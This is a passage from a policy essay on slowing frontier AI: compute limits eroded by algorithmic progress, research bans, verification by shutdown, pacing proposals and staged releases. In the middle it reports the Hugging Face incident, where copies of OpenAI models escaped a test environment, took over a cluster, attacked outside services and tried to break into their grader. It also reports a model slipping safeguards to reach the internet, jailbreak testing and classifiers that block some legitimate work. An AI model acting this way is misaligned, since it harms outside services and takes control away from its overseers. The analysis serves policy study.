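| Protecting whistleblowers | High | None |
| Shutting chip factories | High | None at first, but capacity shrinks as old chips fail |
| Moving compute into declared data centres | Medium | Owners of small clusters may lose physical control of them |
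| Instructing models to refuse research on better AI algorithms | High | Some requests fail |
| Monitoring chips through software | Low | Less privacy |
| Limiting or monitoring consumer computers | Low | Direct intrusion on home users |
| Restricting powerful models to selected users | High | Everyone else loses access |

Several measures are technically ready and are ones users would never notice, so a government could begin with those. But a high grade for technical readiness does not mean that any government has built the necessary organisation or persuaded a rival to admit its inspectors.

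The hard technical problems arise when authorities try to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of the same chip. Monitoring built into the chips could do this with fewer site visits and fewer blunt restrictions, but Barnett and colleagues give it a low rating. An early halt would therefore depend heavily on people and cameras inside data centres.

Moving small clusters would particularly hurt those who run their own models for privacy. A law firm with 24 chips in its basement could keep using its model after the chips had moved, but it would have to trust the new host. Scher and colleagues consider this a modest burden because so many companies already rent computing power remotely, but defenders of open weights want to avoid this kind of dependence.

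Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on new AI chips. This would be simpler to verify, since rival states can watch a factory from outside, and it would not affect users at first. But AI chips typically last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues. A long moratorium would gradually leave existing services with less hardware, and providers would have to ration it or raise prices.

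### How a fixed limit wears out

Suppose a government wants to prevent anyone from building a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and it bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so each year the same capability needs only a third as much compute. After one year it needs about 33 × 10²⁴ operations, after two years 11 × 10²⁴, and after four years 1.2 × 10²⁴. About two months later the requirement falls below the limit, and a developer can train an equally capable model without breaking the rule.

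If a capability needs C operations today, the limit is L, and the requirement falls by a factor of f each year, the limit keeps the capability out of reach for log(C/L) ÷ log(f) years. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, based on historical trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a factor of about six, and Barnett cites estimates from three to 60. The table shows how long a limit of 10²⁴ operations would hold at each rate.

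| Operations needed today | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 10²⁶ | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²⁷ | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Making the limit ten times stricter adds about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest, whatever the starting point.

Scher and colleagues calculate that, to give the same assurance, the size limit for unmonitored clusters would also have to shrink each year by the same factor as algorithmic efficiency grows. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below a single chip after three years if efficiency tripled annually, or after two years if it grew sixfold annually. Barnett warns that if one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, governments probably could not control AI by controlling compute.

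Algorithmic progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to around two years of average progress. If an authority lowered its compute limit on a fixed schedule, a similar invention could suddenly leave that limit too high.

There are also reasons to think the table is too pessimistic. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help a lot in very large training runs but hardly at all in small ones. A developer limited to 10²⁴ operations might therefore gain much less from them than the published rates suggest.

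The rates also describe years in which companies spent heavily on experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. By that formula, a company that kept all its researchers but only a tenth of its compute for experiments would progress at about 35% of its former speed. A sixfold yearly gain would fall to slightly less than twofold, and a limit that would have held for 2.6 years would hold for about seven. The exponents are rough, and Tadepalli chose them to explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, not to design a treaty, but they suggest that restricting experiments would make a training limit last much longer. A rule on how companies divide their compute between research and customers might have some of the same effect without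 a treaty.

### The 2026 Claude models

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the public a rare chance to check these limits against real models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier, and outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train them.

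Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, which is a problem for laws that apply only above that threshold. Anthropic had called the figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, now thinks such a threshold could miss some capable models. He said that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs instead, although it expects that change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

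The MIRI treaty would work better because its ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of Anthropic's figure. A new model trained with a tenth of that figure would still use ten times the treaty's limit. Anthropic published only an upper bound, so one of the smaller Claude models might conceivably fall below the limit, but the treaty would almost certainly have stopped the ones that advanced the frontier.

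The disclosure does shorten the delay the treaty could provide. If a frontier model takes 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁷, a ban at 10²⁴ holds for 2.6 years instead of 3.9, assuming sixfold progress per year. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news "really bad" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since small unmonitored clusters might become dangerous sooner than planners had assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than most Claude models, and that a developer with the latest methods could match it with about 10²⁶. If so, training the most worrying models still takes far more compute than the treaty would allow.

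The treaty's training limit is also out of date. A model that needed 10²⁴ operations to train in November 2025 would have needed about 3.3 × 10²³ a year later if training efficiency had improved threefold, 1.7 × 10²³ if sixfold, and 1.7 × 10²² if sixtyfold. A government that adopted the treaty in December 2026 would need a lower limit to get the protection the drafters intended. At the fastest rate, the ban would have to start near the level at which the draft only requires monitoring.

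Another option, discussed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is to measure pretraining loss instead of compute. Loss shows how poorly a model predicts text, and it falls as the model improves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies set limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone. Loss falls whether the improvement comes from more chips or better algorithms, so more efficient pretraining would not weaken such a limit. But pretraining loss does not capture improvement from reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also harder for outsiders to check than compute, since an inspector who can count chips may have no access to the model being trained on them.

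*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter, after which a regulator examines the model itself. It also recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures. The treaty's monitored band works roughly this way, since the technical body can test the resulting models and adjust the limits. Above 10²⁴, the technical body does not examine a model unless it has granted an exception, so an outdated threshold does more harm there.

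### Lowering the limit and restricting research

MIRI's team proposes to counter erosion by lowering the limit as algorithms improve and by slowing the improvement itself. In an urgent case, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it by consensus. The United States or China could therefore keep an outdated limit in force by withholding its consent.

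Regulators would also face pressure to raise the compute threshold. Epoch AI projects that a fixed threshold will apply to more and more models as compute becomes cheaper, so regulators must either cope with the growing number or raise the threshold. Lowering it would add still more models, many of them from universities and small companies. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it could be done.

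They therefore want to restrict the research, though they describe this as "controversial and normally a bad idea". Signatories would have to ban conducting, funding, teaching or publishing the most dangerous work. A graduate student who found a way to train a general-purpose model with a tenth of the usual compute would have to report it through a secure channel and not publish it. Officials could interview researchers in neighbouring fields, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

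Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Intelligence agencies could plausibly keep track of that many people. But a ban on publishing would also bind the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences and the millions or tens of millions who have at least basic technical knowledge.

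The precedents for restricting research are not very reassuring. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, including private citizens. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, and the Supreme Court never decided whether such a rule violates freedom of speech. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid some dangerous experiments with DNA, whereas many AI researchers would be under a ban they had not chosen and whose purpose they rejected.

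Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", which seems optimistic for hardware research. The treaty would restrict advances in making AI chips, and they acknowledge that some of the same manufacturing processes also produce smartphone chips. An official would have to decide whether to allow the development of a better process that could help both.

Barnett warns that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if models could do the research themselves. Developers could instruct the models they host to refuse such work, but anyone with a copy of the weights could remove that instruction.

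A short halt could avoid much of this burden. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. Over six months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.7 at the slowest of the cited rates and 7.7 at the fastest. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would still exclude a model that took 10²⁶ at the start of the halt. Governments responding to an emergency could stop large training runs first without restricting universities, as long as they did not expect the same limit to remain effective for a decade.

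### When nobody trusts the monitoring

Continued access depends on whether inspectors can confirm that a data centre is serving customers and not secretly training a model. If the technical body could not get enough assurance about a group of chips, the treaty would require their operator to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Inspectors can confirm that a machine has no power much more easily than they can establish what it is computing. Barnett describes shutdown as a last resort, in which rival states disconnect their chips and let each other's inspectors check them.

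Switching the chips off would also end access for everyone whose model ran on them. A hospital would lose a hosted service even if nobody suspected it of wrongdoing. But someone running a small open-weight model on a few chips could continue, because the treaty leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. The shutdown would therefore remove the services whose providers can watch for abuse, while some unsupervised models would keep running.

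Governments might reach this point early in a halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip-based monitoring able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be available within months. Until then, they expect a country would need either inspectors constantly on site or chips that stay switched off. Military data centres are particularly difficult to monitor, since few governments would want a rival's inspectors inside them.

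A partial shutdown would do less harm than a full one. The treaty lets the technical body treat facilities differently, so it could switch off the centres best suited to frontier training and leave others running with slow connections between their chips. The remaining centres might not have enough capacity for every user, in which case someone would have to decide whose work came first.

Barnett wants governments to prepare now by paying for better monitoring technology and requiring new chips to report their location. Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. That would make the chips easier to find and a halt easier to verify. It would also leave more people dependent on machines that a government could switch off.

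## The case for slowing development while companies keep serving customers

In July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies asked the US government to help create a way to slow their industry down. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, eventually collected 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories requested an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow automated AI development.

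The signatories did not specify how much development should slow. Dean Ball, one of them, wrote in a post quoted by Zvi that most signatories Ball knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thinks a slowdown will work only if it is international, and that a bad one could make things worse.

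In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes the appeal of pacing over a pause. Governments could adjust the speed of development to how well society is coping, rather than stop everything and perhaps restart from a worse position. But Leicht complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In September's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models do more of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In its full form, which does not yet exist, each model would build its successor without human help.

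The best outside evidence of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

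METR's main measure was an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

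METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though they are very unsure. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. Epoch AI's own benchmarking had shown no recent speed-up as of August, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, but its size is uncertain, and a doubling is far from the runaway process that Gao fears.

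The reviewers also found signs that a company may be late to notice such a change. In November Anthropic said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

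### Agents that attacked Hugging Face

Amodei's second reason was the Hugging Face incident. In July, many copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape a test environment, take over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attack outside services, including Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. Amodei says the agents acted as a devoted collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and that they also tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei fears that more capable agents with the same disposition could do catastrophic damage.

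Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but milder incidents. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

On its own, the incident supports stronger containment, which a company could build without slowing anything else. It also supports slowing development if models improve faster than people can strengthen containment, so the case for slowing depends partly on how fast research is accelerating.

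### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thought the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, deceive people effectively or carry out cyberattacks. He writes that studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that one or two extra years of alignment work, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk.

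This plan requires existing models to stay in use, at least by researchers. But it would justify a halt as easily as a slowdown, since researchers could study today's models just as well if nobody were training new ones. Amodei opposes a halt for other reasons. In the November sequel, he still rejects stopping or pausing because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

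The benefits are a stronger argument against a long halt than a short one, especially if people keep the models they already have. The worry about authoritarian states depends on how large a lead the United States has. The belief that companies can build advanced AI safely is the hardest to test, and other supporters of pacing reject Amodei's version of it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, not one or two. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland was writing for, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. If talks failed, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

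### Amodei's proposed law

The November essay proposes a federal law with five principles. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

1. A company would assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
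3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee. Banks already have supervisors who work in a similar way.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Nobody could train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. In a passage quoted by Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Amodei presents this as a way to draw a line between mundane uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, which companies have done for years, and dangerous ones, such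 as a chain of models that build one another with no human involved. The developer could still sell the new model during the wait.

Anthropic has started with 14 days, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

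Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude led to a model that Anthropic could no longer control, the waits would add only 84 days in total. Amodei has not offered to wait longer unless competitors must do so too. He argues that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a six-week delay is a serious setback. The day before the November essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

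Others doubt that Amodei should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes Amodei's hope for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a leading company's safety practices. To lead, Anthropic has to keep building more powerful models, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Both objections are reasons not to rely on voluntary promises. They are weaker objections to a law that also binds Anthropic, although Amodei helped shape the proposal.

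### All computing power for customers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes more specific rules, mainly to prevent AI from permanently taking power from humanity. The group published it in August 2026 after less than a week's work and calls the proposals tentative. The paper sets out four options and suggests starting with the simplest and moving to harder ones as the government becomes able to enforce them.

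The first option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those used only inside a company. One way to enforce it is an external-inference minimum, which requires a company to use at least a set share of its compute to serve outside customers. If the minimum were 100%, the company could not train anything. It could still sell as much access to its existing models as it liked, but would have to leave any remaining chips idle.

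A hypothetical company with 100 units of compute shows how large the change would be. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the same group, gives an example of how such a company might divide its compute today. The published shares add up to 98, so the table counts the missing two units under other uses.

| Use of compute | Example split today | First option: 100% for customers | Second option: 70% for customers, 25% for safety |
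|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | Up to 100 | At least 70 |
| Capability research and training | 64 | 0 | At most 5 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 0 | At least 25 |
| Misuse monitoring, idle chips and other uses | 13 | Only idle chips, unless monitoring counts as service | Must fit within the totals above |

Under the first option, capability research falls from 64 units to zero, and the company has up to five times as much compute for its customers as before. It might not find enough buyers for all of it, but prices would probably fall and usage limits would loosen. The company would lose future models but keep its income from the present ones, so it could survive this halt more easily than a shutdown.

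The rule is relatively simple to enforce because it allows no training, so there is no permitted amount to measure. The AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough. It would prefer auditors with extensive access to the company, who could check that work recorded as serving customers really was.

A company could still prepare for the day the ban ended. It might generate and store large amounts of training data, or have a friendly customer produce the data and send it back. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from customers. Engineers could also keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models, and those methods would help later research.

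The rule would also stop safety research that needs the company's own compute. This is a problem for Amodei's argument, which depends on using the time for such research. The group would like to exempt safety work but expects regulators to struggle to distinguish it from capability work. It regards the option as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

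The second option lets training continue on a small scale. A company might have to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, or donate the safety share to nonprofits. In the example, customers get 70 units of compute instead of 19, and capability research gets at most 5 instead of 64.

The real reduction would be smaller, because safety research can also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes this spillover is worth another 5 units. Capability research would then have the equivalent of 10 units, a little under a sixth of what it had before.

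Progress would fall by less than compute. A company could lose more than nine-tenths of its capability compute and keep perhaps a third of its research speed. Tadepalli's rough formula for research progress gives about 32% of the former speed with 5 units of compute and 43% with 10, if research labour stays the same. These figures may be too high, because automated researchers also run on the company's chips and research labour would probably fall too.

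The rule also leaves too little room for monitoring. In the example, the company uses 4 units to check for misuse while serving customers with 19. At the same ratio, serving customers with 70 units would take about 15 units of monitoring, three times the 5 that the two minimums leave. A workable rule would have to count monitoring as part of customer service. It would also have to say whether the percentages apply to all of a company's chips or only to those in use, because the example company's 7 idle units alone exceed the 5 that remain.

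A percentage also has the weakness that the amount of compute it allows grows with the company. If our example company tripled its total compute every year, 5% of the total would equal its original 64 units of capability compute after about 2.3 years. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure the models' capabilities and adjust the minimums. Companies might try to make a model score badly on those tests, but the group thinks auditors could catch this, for example by training the model further on the tested tasks.

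#### Publishing the safety work

Publication is meant to prevent companies from disguising capability research as safety research. A company that did so would pay for the work and then give the results to its competitors. Auditors would mostly check that the company had published its code and results, without having to judge the purpose of every experiment.

But a company might avoid using its best algorithms in safety experiments if it had to reveal them, which would make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project would let companies keep some code private, such as code that reveals a model's design. It would begin with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all on capabilities, and raise it to 25% only if the arrangement worked. As an alternative, it considers having auditors check the safety research privately and estimate how much it helps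 the company's models.

By November the group had moved to proposing a limit on capability research itself. Larsen and Dean would require companies to log every job on their chips, classify it and publish the totals, with an independent auditor checking them. Anything that improved a model's capabilities would count toward the limit, even if it also improved safety. They admit that they cannot define capability research precisely and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

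### Older models for AI research

Under the third option, companies could train new models as fast as they liked but could use only older ones for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests waiting at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for this purpose. A company that finished a model in January could start selling it in February, but its researchers could not use it to build the next model until October.

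The public would then probably get each model before the developer could use it for research. The group thinks this would help society respond, because outsiders would see what a model could do before it contributed to the next one. It would also delay when a model became capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would see these benefits only if companies released their models, and a company that kept its best model private for safety reasons, as Anthropic has recently begun to do, would give outsiders no such preview.

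The rule allows faster progress than minimum shares of compute would while models are weak, and slows progress more once they are strong. Using older models slows progress little if AI adds little to research, but a nine-month delay matters a great deal if AI can make research explosively fast. People who doubt that research will speed up this much may therefore find the rule easier to accept, because they would expect it to change very little.

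Enforcing this restriction is harder than counting chips, because auditors would have to look at a model's activity and decide whether it was helping with AI research. An engineer might ask the newest model to fix a bug in a billing system one minute and in a training system the next. The group thinks auditors could learn to make these judgements with help from AI tools. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them.

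Companies could also exploit the start date of the nine-month wait. Suppose a developer trains a model in January and trains it further in August, giving it new abilities. If the wait runs from January, the company can use the much stronger model in October. If every update restarts the wait, the company cannot use a model for research for another nine months after repairing a security fault. A regulator could require a new wait only after a substantial gain in capability, but someone would have to measure the gain. Amodei's proposal has the same difficulty, since it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities".

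### A ceiling on risk

The fourth option limits risk directly. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the risk that a company's operations would create over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same across companies, and forbid companies from exceeding a set level of risk.

In August, the AI Futures Project described slowing development while companies keep serving customers as the best arrangement if governments could do it well. It gives companies a reason to adopt safer methods even when they cost more. For example, a company that caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals would have to stop using that model and fix the problem, whereas under a limit on compute the company might only continue more slowly.

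The group gives an example that assumes three frontier companies. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time. The group supposes that a ceiling of roughly 1% per company per month could reduce this chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

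The arithmetic is about right. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries an independent 1% risk of disaster, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. By the same method, a 75% total risk corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month, so the ceiling would have to cut the monthly risk by more than half.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If the three companies shared a single risk each month, perhaps because they all relied on the same faulty safety method, the total over 18 months would be only 17%. But 18 months is the group's figure for development at full speed, and slowing down should lengthen the period. Over 30 months, a 1% monthly risk from each company would add up to about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly ceiling of just under 0.6% per company. A monthly ceiling therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the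 total, because slowing down reduces the danger only if the monthly risk falls by enough to offset the extra months.

The group concedes that even a 1% chance is "enormously high" for an event that could mean extinction. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The group also worries that companies would press assessors for favourable estimates, and that a hostile government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute reduces both risks.

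By late November, one of the group's writers had come to oppose using this approach for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies would carry on with official approval. A ceiling might also lead them to slow down too late. As a stopgap, Westover prefers to ban the use of models less than six months old for AI research, or to cap compute for that research at zero or 10% of total compute spending at the end of 2026. Because the 10% limit is tied to a fixed date, it would not grow with the company.

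### How much time the measures would gain

The AI Futures Project has used its own forecasting model to estimate how far several of these measures would delay more dangerous AI.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 15% cap on compute for capability research, starting in January 2027 | About a year |
| 60- to 90-day wait before using new models for research, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
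| 14-day wait, applied to every new model | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same milestones |
| One six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days |

These are rough central estimates, and the group's figures for the waits generously assume that every small improvement is subject to them. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The ranking is more informative than the numbers. Delaying a training run does little to slow progress if researchers spend the six weeks finding better methods for it, whereas a cap on research compute slows the search for those methods.

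Larsen and Dean do not expect even a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate a lasting agreement. Amodei hopes for a similar amount of time but expects it to achieve much more. They disagree mainly about how quickly alignment research can succeed, and there is little evidence yet to settle that.

The group's members also disagree about when to begin. In August, they all wanted aggressive pacing by the time a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought aggressive pacing was clearly worth starting immediately, while others saw little or no benefit in that. They all supported immediate trials of milder rules, especially a safety minimum of 5% to 20%.

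### The Institute for Progress's conditions

The IFP report, in which Fist and colleagues recommend preparing for a slowdown, treats the July letter more cautiously. It divides the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response.

It finds the most support for the first. The length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled about every seven months. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved on the starting result by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. In a simple forecast by METR, AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, for instance if developers run short of data, or if skill at problems with checkable answers does not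 carry over to messier work.

The other two claims rest more on argument than on measurement. IFP takes the dangers seriously, but also counts the medicines and economic growth that a slowdown might postpone. It would act in advance only where a measure:

- targets work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- does not slow the spread of existing AI, and ideally speeds it up;
- costs little, or brings other benefits, if the danger turns out to be small;
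- does not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoids creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The external-inference minimum does well on the second condition because it moves compute toward customers, but it does badly on the first because it cuts all capability research, including work that poses no serious danger. The wait before using new models for research is better targeted but would require auditors to review much of what a company's staff do. A risk ceiling comes closest to meeting the first condition but is the most open to misuse.

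IFP's own proposal, to redirect people and compute only past an agreed danger threshold, is meant to meet these conditions. Progress under such a rule might still be much faster than it is today. The report also warns that if governments have no plan ready when a serious incident happens, the public may demand a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres. That would slow AI research but also limit the compute available to everyone who uses existing models.

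## The case for holding back or withdrawing releases instead

A government could also leave training alone and control releases. Developers would keep building stronger models, each one would reach the public in stages, and a regulator could block a release or recall a model already in service. Amodei made this case in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, five months before he proposed a law that also covered training. He compared frontier models with airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers.

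Supporters of this approach are mainly worried about misuse. A criminal cannot use a model to attack a bank without access to it. If a hosted model proves dangerous after release, the provider can switch it off within hours. A company can also give vetted defenders access first, so that they can repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official gave a similar reason for restricting Anthropic's models in June. The official wanted them locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

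Releases are also easier to police than training. A regulator can try to buy a model to find out whether a company is selling it, but needs inspectors in data centres to confirm that the company has stopped training the next one.

### How a staged release works

A staged release begins with testing. Anthropic says that before it launched Claude Fable 5, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get around the model's safeguards. They mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and did not find one.

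Next, the developer gives the model to a small group that has a good use for it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. They had about two months to do this before Anthropic sold a model of this class to the public. Despite the vetting, outsiders gained access to the restricted model in April using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

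The developer adds safeguards before widening access. In June, Anthropic sold one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to trusted partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used and went to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers is then more likely to reach a harmless task than a dangerous one. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable than in any earlier launch, so it also refuses more legitimate work.

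After the wide release, the developer watches for misuse, updates the classifiers and, if these measures fail, withdraws the model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through similar stages. The German broadcaster DW reported that Washington asked OpenAI to limit the first release to vetted partners. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes an announcement by a developer that is evidently OpenAI. In it, the company said it had previewed the models' capabilities to the government and told it which partners were taking part. It called the limited release a "short-term step" toward broader availability. The wider release followed in July.

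It is debatable how voluntary this was. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release and agree on trusted partners for early use. But *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the GPT-5.6 preview "government-mandated". S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's procedure. The bureau had already used those tools on Anthropic.

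### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

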